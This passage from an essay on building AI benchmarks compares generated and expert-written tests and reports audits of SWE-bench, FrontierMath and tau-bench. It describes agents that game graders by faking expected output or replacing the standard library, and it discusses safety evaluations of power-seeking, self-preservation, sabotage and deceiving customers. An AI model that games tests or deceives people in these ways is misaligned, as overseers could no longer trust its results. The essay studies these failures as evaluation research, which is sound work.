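CHASE also hides answers in documents. The generator writes a question and an answer with several points, then spreads the points over different documents and adds material that answers similar questions. In one example, a student wants to know how to refuse a rent increase, and other passages explain how to raise the rent on a sublet flat. A second model checks that none of the added material belongs in the answer. A refund task could work the same way, with Dana's delivery date in an email, a mention of the opened box in a chat log, and a similar policy from another shop in the same folder.

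GPT-4o wrote the document questions and answered 55.3% of them correctly. GPT-4o-mini wrote the mathematics problems and solved 48.4%. The best scores among the 15 models tested were 63.2% on the document questions and 65.4% on the mathematics. When the team just asked for challenging problems, GPT-4o scored 78% on the document questions and 88.9% on the mathematics, and 34 of the 100 mathematics problems had errors.

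The CHASE problems were hard because of filtering as well as backwards construction. The team discarded about three quarters of the mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which cut the set from about 1,500 to 500. This implies that GPT-4o-mini had solved nearly 90% of the original set. Problems from the simpler method went through the same filter, so building backwards clearly helped, but the test would have been much easier without the filter.

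A filter like this also concentrates mistakes. Suppose 75 of the 1,500 problems, or 5%, have a wrong answer in the key. A model that solves one of these correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps all 75, and they make up 15% of the remaining 500. Patel and colleagues relied on models to check the problems and accept that some are probably ambiguous or have wrong answers, so some of the failures on their tests are probably caused by errors in the key.

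In programming, a generator can check its answers by running code. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model change some of the conditions of an existing competition problem, then write two solutions to the new problem, a fast one and a slow one that tries every possibility. The slow one would run out of time in a contest, but it is simple enough to trust on small inputs. If the two disagree on any test input, the system discards the problem. This removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%.

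A generator can write sound problems that are too hard for it to solve, but only about 4.2% of AutoCode's problems were of this kind. Expert competitors thought 3.2% of the problems were good enough for the top international student contests. Most of the others combined known techniques. They tested knowledge or careful coding and required little original thinking. The human problem-setters whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed also start from existing problems, so the difference is in how they use those problems.

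Both methods depend on checks that are easy to run, such as having a model verify that three times four is twelve or having a computer run two programs. These checks can't settle whether the shop should refund a cracked kettle in full. The methods also tend to produce tasks that are hard because the solver has to find many facts or complete many steps. The task with the open dispute at Dana's bank is short, but it is hard because the agent doesn't think to ask.

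### Can a model tell which tasks are hard?

A generator that aims for difficulty has to know which of its tasks are difficult. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, tested this with GPT-4o mini on questions modelled on MMLU-Pro. They defined a question's actual difficulty as the share of a group of models that got it wrong, and tried three ways of predicting it:

| How GPT-4o mini set the difficulty | Spearman correlation with actual difficulty |
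|---|---|
| The prompt asked for a level from 1 to 10 | 0.021 |
| It rated the finished question | 0.089 |
| It answered the question several times, and the team counted mismatches with the key | 0.415 |

The first two are close to useless. The third works fairly well because the model attempts the question instead of giving an opinion on it.

The team's generator, BenchMaker, uses this count to find its hardest questions, then shows them to the model and asks for harder ones. In mathematics, models' error rate was 76.8% on the hardest fifth of BenchMaker's questions and 75.2% on the hardest questions in the hand-made MATH benchmark. In the comparison with MMLU-Pro, the rates were 75.9% and 75.1%. But MMLU-Pro seems to have no difficulty labels, so that comparison is probably between BenchMaker's hardest questions and ordinary human-written ones.

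Counting mismatches with the answer key has the same weakness as CHASE's filter. If the key is wrong and the model is right every time, the question gets the highest difficulty score. Yuan, Feng and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found that six (7.5%) were broken. If all the broken questions were in the hardest fifth, they would make up 37.5% of it. The real share is probably lower, because BenchMaker rechecks the key when the model's usual answer conflicts with it. Still, adding the answer-correction steps lowered the error rate on the hardest mathematics questions from 62.8% to 51.5%, before other techniques raised it again.

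People aren't good at predicting what models find hard either. The human difficulty labels in MATH correlated at only 0.143 with the models' error rates. An expert who writes refund tasks should therefore run them on a few agents before calling any of the tasks difficult.

GPT-4o's difficulty labels are inconsistent. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), the model was told to write hard programming problems. It wrote 385, then labelled 384 of them as medium. It also labelled most of the real hard problems in the study as easy, so its labels don't show that the generated problems were of medium difficulty.

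Models are no better at judging quality. o3's ratings of AutoCode's problems correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty. The experts agreed with one another on quality at 0.71, and o3 agreed with GPT-4o at 0.72. A team using o3 and GPT-4o to check each other might have trusted their strong agreement, although neither model's ratings reflected what the experts meant by quality.

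One of the few comparisons with recent generators relies on models' judgments of the problems. *CHIMERA* (2026), which describes a set of training problems, had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro write problems in mathematics and physics. Two other models compared these with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, and ranked the generated ones higher on average. *CHIMERA* interprets this as a sign that the generated problems are comparable in clarity and depth of reasoning. How often strong models solve each set would be much better evidence of difficulty, and easy to collect.

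### Exam questions for medical students

Medical schools have tested generated questions more carefully than most AI researchers have, by putting them in the same exams as questions from their own teachers. They usually report a difficulty index and a discrimination index. The difficulty index is the share of students who answer correctly, so a high value means an easy question. The discrimination index is the share of the best students who answer correctly minus the share of the weakest students who do. If 90% of the best and 60% of the weakest get a question right, its discrimination index is 0.30. A common minimum is 0.20.

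*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* reports the clearest difference. In that study, 159 students took an exam with both kinds of question. Average discrimination was 0.19 for the generated questions and 0.29 for the human ones, a statistically significant difference. Discrimination was below 0.20 for 56% of the generated questions and 26% of the human ones. The five best generated questions were nearly as good as the five best human ones, at 0.44 and 0.49. The five worst generated questions averaged −0.07, meaning weak students did slightly better on them than strong ones, while the five worst human questions averaged 0.11. The generator's main problem was therefore its worst questions, which a trial run would have identified.

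Other trials found smaller differences. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, students answered 70% of the generated questions and 64% of the human ones correctly. Discrimination was 0.24 for the generated questions and 0.28 for the human ones. Neither difference was significant. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* compared 15 questions from a customised GPT, given lecture slides and old exams, with 14 from the faculty. The two sets were about equally easy (79% and 81% correct), and both discriminated badly, at 0.08 and 0.09. The team had excluded a fifteenth faculty question with a discrimination of −0.22, which would have lowered the faculty's average to about 0.07, just below the generator's.

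A review, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, combined two studies of ChatGPT 3.5 and estimated that its questions scored 0.07 lower on discrimination than human-written ones, with a confidence interval from 0.34 lower to 0.20 higher. This interval is too wide for the estimate to be of much use. In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4's questions also discriminated less well than human-written ones.

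The generated questions had lower average discrimination in all three trials and in the review's combined estimate, but most of these differences could be due to chance. Generated questions seem likely to discriminate slightly less well, though the gap may have shrunk with newer models.

These exams also show that easy questions can still be good ones. *Inclusion of MCQs written by radiology residents in their annual evaluation* compared residents' questions with their teachers'. The residents' questions were easier (81% correct versus 64%) but better at separating stronger from weaker test-takers (a discrimination of 0.34 versus 0.23). So the higher scores on the remade CondaQA don't by themselves make it a worse test. But very easy questions can't separate test-takers much. If the average score is 98%, the stronger and weaker halves can differ by at most four points, with one at 100% and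 the other at 96%.

Evidence from students also transfers poorly to AI. A question that separates good medical students from weak ones may not separate any two current models, because all of them were trained on the textbook.

### When experts run out of questions

There may also be a limit to how hard hand-curated tests can get. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful hard question is one that the best models can't reliably solve, that has a definite answer, and that a person can write with reasonable effort. As models improve, question-writers have to work closer to the limit of what experts know. Few people can write questions at that level, and checking them is just as hard. Research mathematicians reportedly took months to produce the few hundred problems in FrontierMath. By September 2026, models had solved nearly all the problems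 in its hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

Marro and colleagues argue that making problems longer doesn't solve this, because it often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty. Formal proof software doesn't remove the need for human understanding either, since someone has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. They expect that people will eventually be unable to write hard enough questions, verify the reference answers, judge whole solutions, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Any one of these failures would break the usual way of building a benchmark.

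Their alternative is to have models write the questions and criticize one another's answers. People only decide narrow disputes, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof. An answer counts as correct if nobody has shown an error in it. To keep out impossible questions, the system accepts a question only if the model that wrote it gives an answer that survives criticism from all the other models.

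Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer the others' questions, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 pairs of question and answer. When the model that wrote a question claimed that an answer was wrong, the remaining models judged the dispute. They were unanimous in about 93% of these disputes, and the other 44 disputes went to people with advanced degrees. The final ranking of the models had Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their rankings on three sets of competition problems, which isn't surprising for a group with abilities as far apart as those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2.

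The experiment supports one part of the argument well, that finding a specific error is much easier than solving the problem. Using GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth, the team found that the models answered correctly between 16% and 99% of the time, but that even weak models' criticisms were right 88% to 96% of the time. Replacing the human judges with GPT-3.5 hardly changed the ranking. If finding errors is that much easier, people may be able to judge between models that are better at mathematics than they are.

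But it doesn't show that models can write the hard questions once experts no longer can. The published samples look like standard university exercises. One from Claude 4.5 Opus is to find the singular points and genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴, and one from GPT-5.2 is to find the entropy of a map that is a textbook example. A mathematician could write and check these without much trouble, and a model that gets 99% right has almost no room to improve. Part of the reason is probably that a question is accepted only if its author's answer holds up, so a model can't easily submit a question it can't solve. CHASE tries to avoid this limit by building questions backwards.

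The definition of correctness also has a gap, because an answer counts as correct if no model notices its error. The team looked for such errors by comparing unrefuted answers to the same question. In about 4% of pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. For pairs of the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. That is reassuring, but the comparison can't detect a mistake that both models make.

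Experts can also start with the answer and build the task around it. An auditor who hides one false invoice among ten thousand real ones knows which is false, even if finding it would take the auditor far longer than a week. This works as long as the auditor hasn't missed another false invoice in the pile. People can therefore write some tasks they couldn't solve themselves, so human authorship is less limited than the argument assumes.

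The limit also depends on the field. In research mathematics, no one decides what is true, and models may reach results that no expert can check. For refunds, the shop owner decides the right answer and will still know it however capable the agent becomes. τ-Knowledge's banking domain shows that people could still write hard service tasks in 2026. Eventually agents may handle every refund correctly. No expert could then write a fair task that separates them, but the shop could choose the cheapest agent.

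## What hand curation costs and how often it goes wrong

Audits in 2026 found serious faults in several of the best-known hand-made benchmarks, including one in which three experts had checked every task. Yet when a generated refund test disagrees with one that experts wrote, people tend to blame the generator. Most studies of generators also count such disagreements as generator errors, because they treat the hand-made benchmark as correct.

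### The price of an expert's question

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 35 mathematicians spent three days in May 2026 at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig writing research-level questions with known answers. They and 14 others who contributed from elsewhere produced 100 questions. The contributors weren't paid for the questions, but the institute covered model fees and outside participants' travel and accommodation.

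The workshop took 105 person-days, or about one day per question. Each question would therefore cost about $400 at $50 an hour, or $800 at $100 an hour. This estimate is rough because contributors also worked before and after the workshop and spent part of it trying out a chatbot on their own research. It is still close to the $500 to $1,000 that *AutoGym* gives for an expert's office task, so that figure looks high for office work.

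Much of the day went into making a question usable as a test. Each answer had to be unique and hard to guess, and the question couldn't depend on unpublished work. Five current models then attempted the question, and the platform rejected it if more than three succeeded. Finally, contributors wrote out a full solution, and several discovered while doing so that their answer was wrong.

According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, more than 70 mathematicians created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. It originally had 350 problems, about five per mathematician. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days. If a second mathematician checked an answer by solving the problem independently,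 at $100 an hour, the check would cost hundreds of dollars, and sometimes thousands.

Checking tasks is expensive even when nobody has to write them. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, takes its tasks from old bug reports. To make a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). That is about 5,100 reviews, or ten for every task kept. If a review took half an hour at $50 an hour, the reviews cost about $255 for each task kept.

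Medical and professional tests need experts for grading too. The 262 physicians behind HealthBench wrote about 185 grading criteria each. If each criterion took five minutes, they spent about 4,000 hours in total. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, trained reviewers grade the answers, so the grading must be repeated for every model. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive".

### A correct fix that fails

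In SWE-bench, the model gets a bug report and the old code, and has to write a fix. The grader runs tests that the software's maintainers wrote for their own fix, which the model never sees. One faulty task that OpenAI describes involves pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes:

1. A user reports that the diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable marked as text, the user would like the diagram to show "a : String".
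2. A maintainer fixes the problem. The fix includes a new function called `get_annotation`, and the maintainer's tests load that function by name.
3. A model receives the user's report, which doesn't mention `get_annotation`.
4. The model writes a fix that draws the right diagram, but gives its function a different name.
5. The test file tries to load `get_annotation`, can't find it, and stops with an error. The model fails the task.

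A refund test with the same fault would fail an agent that sent Dana the right $36 but didn't label the refund with a code that one clerk had made up.

The maintainer knew the software well, and the tests were suitable for checking the maintainer's own fix, but they should not have been used to grade other fixes. In another faulty task, the maintainers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests check all three, but the model gets a description of only one.

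### How many tasks are broken?

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the fix was written. In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task description left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

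The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because tasks that models fail are more likely to be broken. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. The true rate is probably higher, since the 362 tasks outside the audit may have faults too, especially tests that accept wrong fixes.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks further, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that classed 15% to 24% of the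 tasks as unsolvable.

Yet the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a third of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 66%, so models must be passing many of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that miss an incomplete fix, but that was the main fault in only 4% to 9% of the benchmark's tasks. Even if models passed all of those, they could score only about 76%, which is still below the best score. Models therefore probably also passed tasks that require something the description doesn't mention, either by guessing well or by remembering the original fix.

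OpenAI found signs of such memory in SWE-bench Verified. One task requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score. The best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months.

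These audits are weaker evidence against expert authors than they seem, because programs collected the tasks from software projects and nobody wrote the original tests to grade models. OpenAI itself concludes that experienced developers should write new benchmarks specifically for grading models.

FrontierMath's errors are harder to excuse, because expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems as a test. In its earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In June 2026 it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, so 42% had contained errors. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of 50 problems (38%) had contained errors.

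Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. Simple arithmetic explains how that can happen. Suppose a share b of the tasks is impossible to pass, every model passes a share f regardless of ability, and a model solves a share p of the sound tasks. Its score is then

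score = (1 − b − f) × p + f

In a refund test with b = 20% and f = 10%, an agent that handles 90% of sound tasks correctly scores 73%, and one that handles 80% scores 66%. The better agent still comes first, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, so the shop needs about twice as many tasks to detect it as reliably. The formula fails when a fault helps some models more than others. For example, the hidden `edit_only` requirement favors a model that remembers the software's release notes.

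### Passing by doing nothing

An agent can pass some of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. In one of them, a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket.

In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the study that found this flaw, Zhu reports that a do-nothing agent scored 38% in the airline domain. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high setting, scored 35%, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% in the original τ-bench study. A company that relied on these scores would have chosen the do-nothing agent over either model.

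The check that the agent told the customer the required facts has a similar weakness, because an agent can pass it by listing every possible answer. Dana's agent could tell her that her refund might be $36, $40, $61 or nothing.

An audit of five terminal benchmarks found that agents trying to cheat could exploit the graders in over 15% of tasks. The audit grew out of work by Bercovich, who had built an automated check that asks agents to hack a task before it goes live. Some agents only faked the output that the test expected, while others replaced parts of the programming language's standard library. Most agents may never try such tricks, so the finding doesn't mean that 15% of ordinary passes are false, but it is a weakness in tests that people use to compare competing products.

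Lenient graders can change rankings as well as scores. When researchers added better tests to SWE-bench Verified, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard ranks changed, according to Zhu.

### Who finds the errors

People who favour hand curation can reasonably reply that these errors came to light because experts could look at each item and explain what was wrong with it. A generated benchmark that nobody has read may have just as many faults, and its reported error rate will be lower only because nobody has checked the items.

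FrontierMath supports the second half of that reply, since its apparent error rate rose from 2% to 42% as the checking became more thorough. Majurski and Matuszek read 120 generated textbook questions and found that 7.5% were not completely correct, but their check is hardly comparable to an audit of that kind. Their result doesn't show that generated questions are more reliable than FrontierMath's problems, which are also much harder to check.

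The first half is only partly true, because models found many of the errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review, done before the full human review, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. In Leipzig, contributors caught some mistakes by reading one another's questions, and a model then flagged 16 more possible problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the team removed three. After later comparisons with models' solutions, authors corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

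Experts still decided whether each of these flags was right, and the people who wrote the questions could explain what they had meant, which isn't possible for a fully generated question because it has no author.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, tested how well a model can find faults in benchmark tasks on its own. One agent collects a task's instructions, files and grading code, and a second looks for faults. The second agent has to cite the file that contains the problem, explain why it matters, and rate it as major if it makes the task unsolvable. In the main audit, this agent read only the tasks, but in another mode it also read records of models' attempts at them.

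The main audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to about 42% in medicine and in safety and alignment. Some of the benchmarks probably include model-written items, so these rates don't reflect hand-made tests alone.

The team checked the auditor by measuring its precision (the share of its reported faults that were real) and recall (the share of known faults it found). The table gives a strict figure first, then one that also counts partial matches.

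| Comparison | Reported faults | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked major faults from 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% / 91% | not measured |
| People checked major faults in SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% / 96% | not measured |
| Maintainers' own fixes to Terminal-Bench 2 | 24 | 58% / 71% | 67% / 81% |
| Known faults in BixBench | 28 | 50% / 71% | 63% / 79% |
| Known faults in ScienceAgentBench | 27 | 41% / 52% | 83% / 92% |

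The low precision in the last three rows is partly misleading, because a real fault counts as a false alarm if it wasn't already on the list. The team checked faults the auditor had reported in Terminal-Bench 2 tasks outside the maintainers' list, and confirmed 73% on the strict measure. But the 92% for SWE-bench Verified is based on only 25 cases, in the mode where the auditor also reads attempts.

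If the strict 73% applied to the whole audit, the rate of major faults would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. If partial matches also counted, it would be about 23%. Both figures leave out faults the auditor missed.

For a shop with 1,000 refund tasks and similar rates, the auditor would flag about 257 tasks, of which about 190 would really be broken. If it found two thirds of all broken tasks, it would miss another 90 or so, which would stay in the test. An expert would still have to separate the real faults from the false alarms, but checking only the flagged tasks, at 15 minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost about $3,200 instead of $12,500 for the full set. The auditor is a good first pass for both generated and hand-made tasks.

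Models may also be worse at noticing faults in hard problems than in code. SOOHAK, a mathematics benchmark that 64 mathematicians wrote without AI help, includes a separate set of 99 flawed problems from quality control, which tests whether models notice that a problem has no proper answer. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* reports that no model reached 50% on this set. The models had to notice the flaw while solving the problem, which is harder than looking for flaws on request, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the auditor's low rate for mathematics may partly reflect wrong answers that it couldn't recognise.

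### Wrong knowledge or wrong grading

Whether these faults count against experts depends on their cause. In the four Leipzig questions with corrected answers, mathematicians had made mistakes in their own field. Some of FrontierMath's errors are probably mathematical mistakes too, although Epoch's published totals don't separate these from faulty checking scripts. Contributors to both benchmarks are asked for problems near the limit of their ability, so mistakes are likely. A refund clerk deciding what Dana should get has a task well within their ability and will probably make fewer mistakes.

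The do-nothing agent exposes a different weakness. The airline was right to refuse the refund, and the expected database was correct. Zhu calls this a fault in the task, because an agent without the relevant ability can reach the right outcome, whereas a software test that accepts wrong code is a fault in the grader. More knowledge of airlines or software would not have helped much in either case. The designers needed to think about how an agent could pass without doing the job, and running a do-nothing agent through the test would have revealed the problem.

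Generators have no obvious advantage here. ClawEnvKit's database task gave 45% of the completion score for repeating the request and creating an empty file. A team can also fix a grader without replacing the expert's tasks, so bad grading code is a reason to have a programmer or a model help the expert.

Wang and colleagues argue that experts leave out context because it seems obvious to them. For example, a clerk might write a task that depends on the delivery date and forget to say that the shop counts from the following day. In Wang and colleagues' audit, unclear or incomplete instructions made up 65% of the major faults in mathematics and 69% in science. An outsider, or a model given only what the task states, is well placed to find such gaps.

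### How long a hand-made test lasts

*AI co-mathematician* (2026), which presents a system for mathematical research, quotes a description of FrontierMath's Tier 4 suggesting that some of its problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". Models solved nearly all of them within about 14 months. The first and last scores below come from QbitAI. The others come from *AI co-mathematician* and three Epoch AI posts: *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

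| System | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected problems | 97.6% |

The correction explains part of the jump in the last row. The AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems in its test. If none of the 19 faulty problems could be answered correctly before the correction, it had already solved about three quarters of the sound ones. The errors made the benchmark look further from saturation than it was.

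OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems. That access probably doesn't explain the rise, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

The Leipzig questions lasted even less time. In May 2026 the best model solved 44 of the 100 in a single attempt, and in September two models solved 91. The later models could search the web and run code, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but models have now solved all but one of the questions. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limit for testing the best models. They remain useful for weaker ones, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 41.

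Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its estimated standard error to get R. The saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied, and 0.7 or more counts as high. Its standard error uses the square root of the number of tasks, instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. For a test with 400 tasks and scores of 90% and 85%, this gives an index of 0.79. Using the full 400 would give about 0.01. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice, although the order of the benchmarks changes little.

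Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, and larger ones were less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is some evidence that they stay useful longer. Fully synthetic benchmarks also had low saturation, but they were too new for a fair comparison.

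Experts can also make a test last by choosing problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), Bloom selected 68 of 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, judging them by interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so there is no answer key to get wrong, though someone still has to translate the conjecture into Lean correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. The method suits mathematics because it has a supply of unsolved problems and, unlike a refund desk, software that can check a solution.

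## Generated scenarios in tests of model safety and behaviour

Most of the tests discussed so far measure abilities. The shop's owner can say that Dana should get $36, and a grader can check whether she got it. The owner may also want to know whether the agent would ever cheat Dana. For example, if a manager has told it to keep refunds down, it could tell her that the shop never takes back opened kettles. This question is about a tendency, meaning what a model does when it has several options.

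An agent that works out $36 in an artificial task can probably do the same for a real customer, but telling Dana the truth in an artificial task shows only what the agent does in that task. The owner wants to know how often the agent would lie to real customers. Nobody knows the true rate before the agent starts work, so there is no answer key for that question.

The scenario can also cause the behaviour being tested or hide it. If the manager threatens to delete the agent unless refunds fall by half before noon, the agent may lie under pressure that no real shop would apply. If the manager orders it to deceive the customer and leave no trace, the agent may conclude that this is a test and behave better than usual. Slightly wrong generated scenarios could therefore distort the results more here than in a test of refund arithmetic.

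### Asking a model what it would say

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write 154 datasets about tendencies such as wanting power, holding political views or flattering the user. They made 133 of these in the same way:

1. A model gets a description of a person, for example someone who is agreeable. It writes thousands of statements that this person would agree with, and thousands that the person would disagree with.
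2. Another model estimates how likely each statement is to have the right label. The team keeps up to 500 statements per label, starting with the most certain.
3. The tested model sees each statement and answers whether it would say such a thing. Its score is the share of answers that match the tendency.

Crowdworkers checked at least 100 examples from each dataset. Across the 133 datasets, they judged 95.7% of the labels correct (one section of the paper gives 95.5%) and gave the examples an average relevance rating of 4.4 out of 5.

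These figures measure item validity. For example, the statement "I dislike reading fictional stories" has the right label if agreeing with it is a sign of a less open personality. The figures don't measure whether a model's answer predicts anything it would do. Perez and colleagues are careful to write about "stated" desires, and they warn that a model may claim to want wealth only because such sentences are common in its training text.

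The crowdworkers also noticed that most statements expressed strong versions of a tendency, and that quality was lower on complex topics. The filter may have partly caused the first problem, since blunt statements are the easiest to label with confidence.

One part of the collection covers 16 tendencies related to AI risk with about 24,500 multiple-choice questions. People wrote roughly a third of them, and the rest were generated. In 2024, researchers gave both kinds to the same models. On average, GPT-3.5's results differed by 14 percentage points between the two kinds, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the generated ones.

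The two sets give opposite descriptions of the same model, and there is no reference answer to show which is right, so the human-written set can't be assumed correct. When two tests of ability disagree by that much, one is probably harder, and both may still rank models correctly. Both sets contained errors, such as missing answer choices, wrong answer keys and options that hinted at the answer. A judge model rated the generated questions higher, at 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2, although models' ratings of test quality have been poor evidence elsewhere.

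The researchers then had newer models rewrite the questions. The gap shrank to two or three points, but only after they steered the generator towards the topics in the human-written set. So at least part of the gap came from the choice of topics, the kind of choice experts say they should make.

### Bloom's four stages

Newer tools put a model in a situation and watch what it does. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an open-source tool from Anthropic that does this for any tendency a researcher can describe. The researcher writes the description, adds example conversations if there are any, and chooses the settings. Models do the rest in four stages:

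1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and works out what the test should measure and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** It invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user, tools and instructions for the tested model.
3. **Rollout.** It plays the user and makes up the tools' responses, adapting as it goes, until the tested model shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
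4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The shop's owner could describe the behaviour as "misstates the return policy to save the shop money" and have a hundred customers and managers generated by the afternoon. Gupta and colleagues built tests of four tendencies, including self-preservation and sabotage, and ran them on 16 models, which they say took only a few days.

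They validated the tool in two ways. To check the judge, they scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which put the other judges at a disadvantage.

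To test whether Bloom can detect a tendency, the team secretly instructed a model to show each of ten odd behaviours and ran Bloom on the altered and unaltered versions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but when the team read the conversations, it found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom's result was probably correct there too.

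This is good evidence that the judge reads conversations much as people do and that Bloom can separate a model with a strong tendency from one without it. It provides little evidence about the scenarios' realism or coverage. A model told to be relentlessly peppy will probably be peppy in any conversation, so even an unrealistic scenario will reveal the tendency. An agent that cheats customers only near the end of a bad quarter would do so in very few scenarios, and Bloom might not generate any of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how common a behaviour is in the models they test.

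The elicitation rate also depends on which models run the test. One comparison changed only the model playing the user, keeping the scenarios and the judge the same. For a trait called "increasing pep", the altered and unaltered models' scores differed by about six points on the ten-point scale when Opus 4.1 played the user, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. The scenarios themselves vary with the model that writes them. Asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. An elicitation rate of 30% is therefore specific to a particular combination of models and settings, and Gupta and colleagues ask people to cite such rates together with the configuration.

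Rankings may be more stable than rates. Bloom ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, and the order matched that of an earlier Anthropic test, although the rates differed. Four models would match in order by luck one time in 24, but the match may also reflect the examples the team gave Bloom, which followed the earlier test's pattern.

### An argument from scarce expertise to generation

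Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) had models write the scenarios for *PropensityBench* and people review every one. The scenarios are about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that copy themselves without permission. Each one needs a believable job in the field, a safe way and a dangerous way to do it, and working tools for both. The team argues that crowdworkers can't write such scenarios and that nobody can write thousands of them by hand. People who defend hand curation usually start from the same scarcity of expertise but conclude that experts have to write the test, because a generator lacks that expertise.

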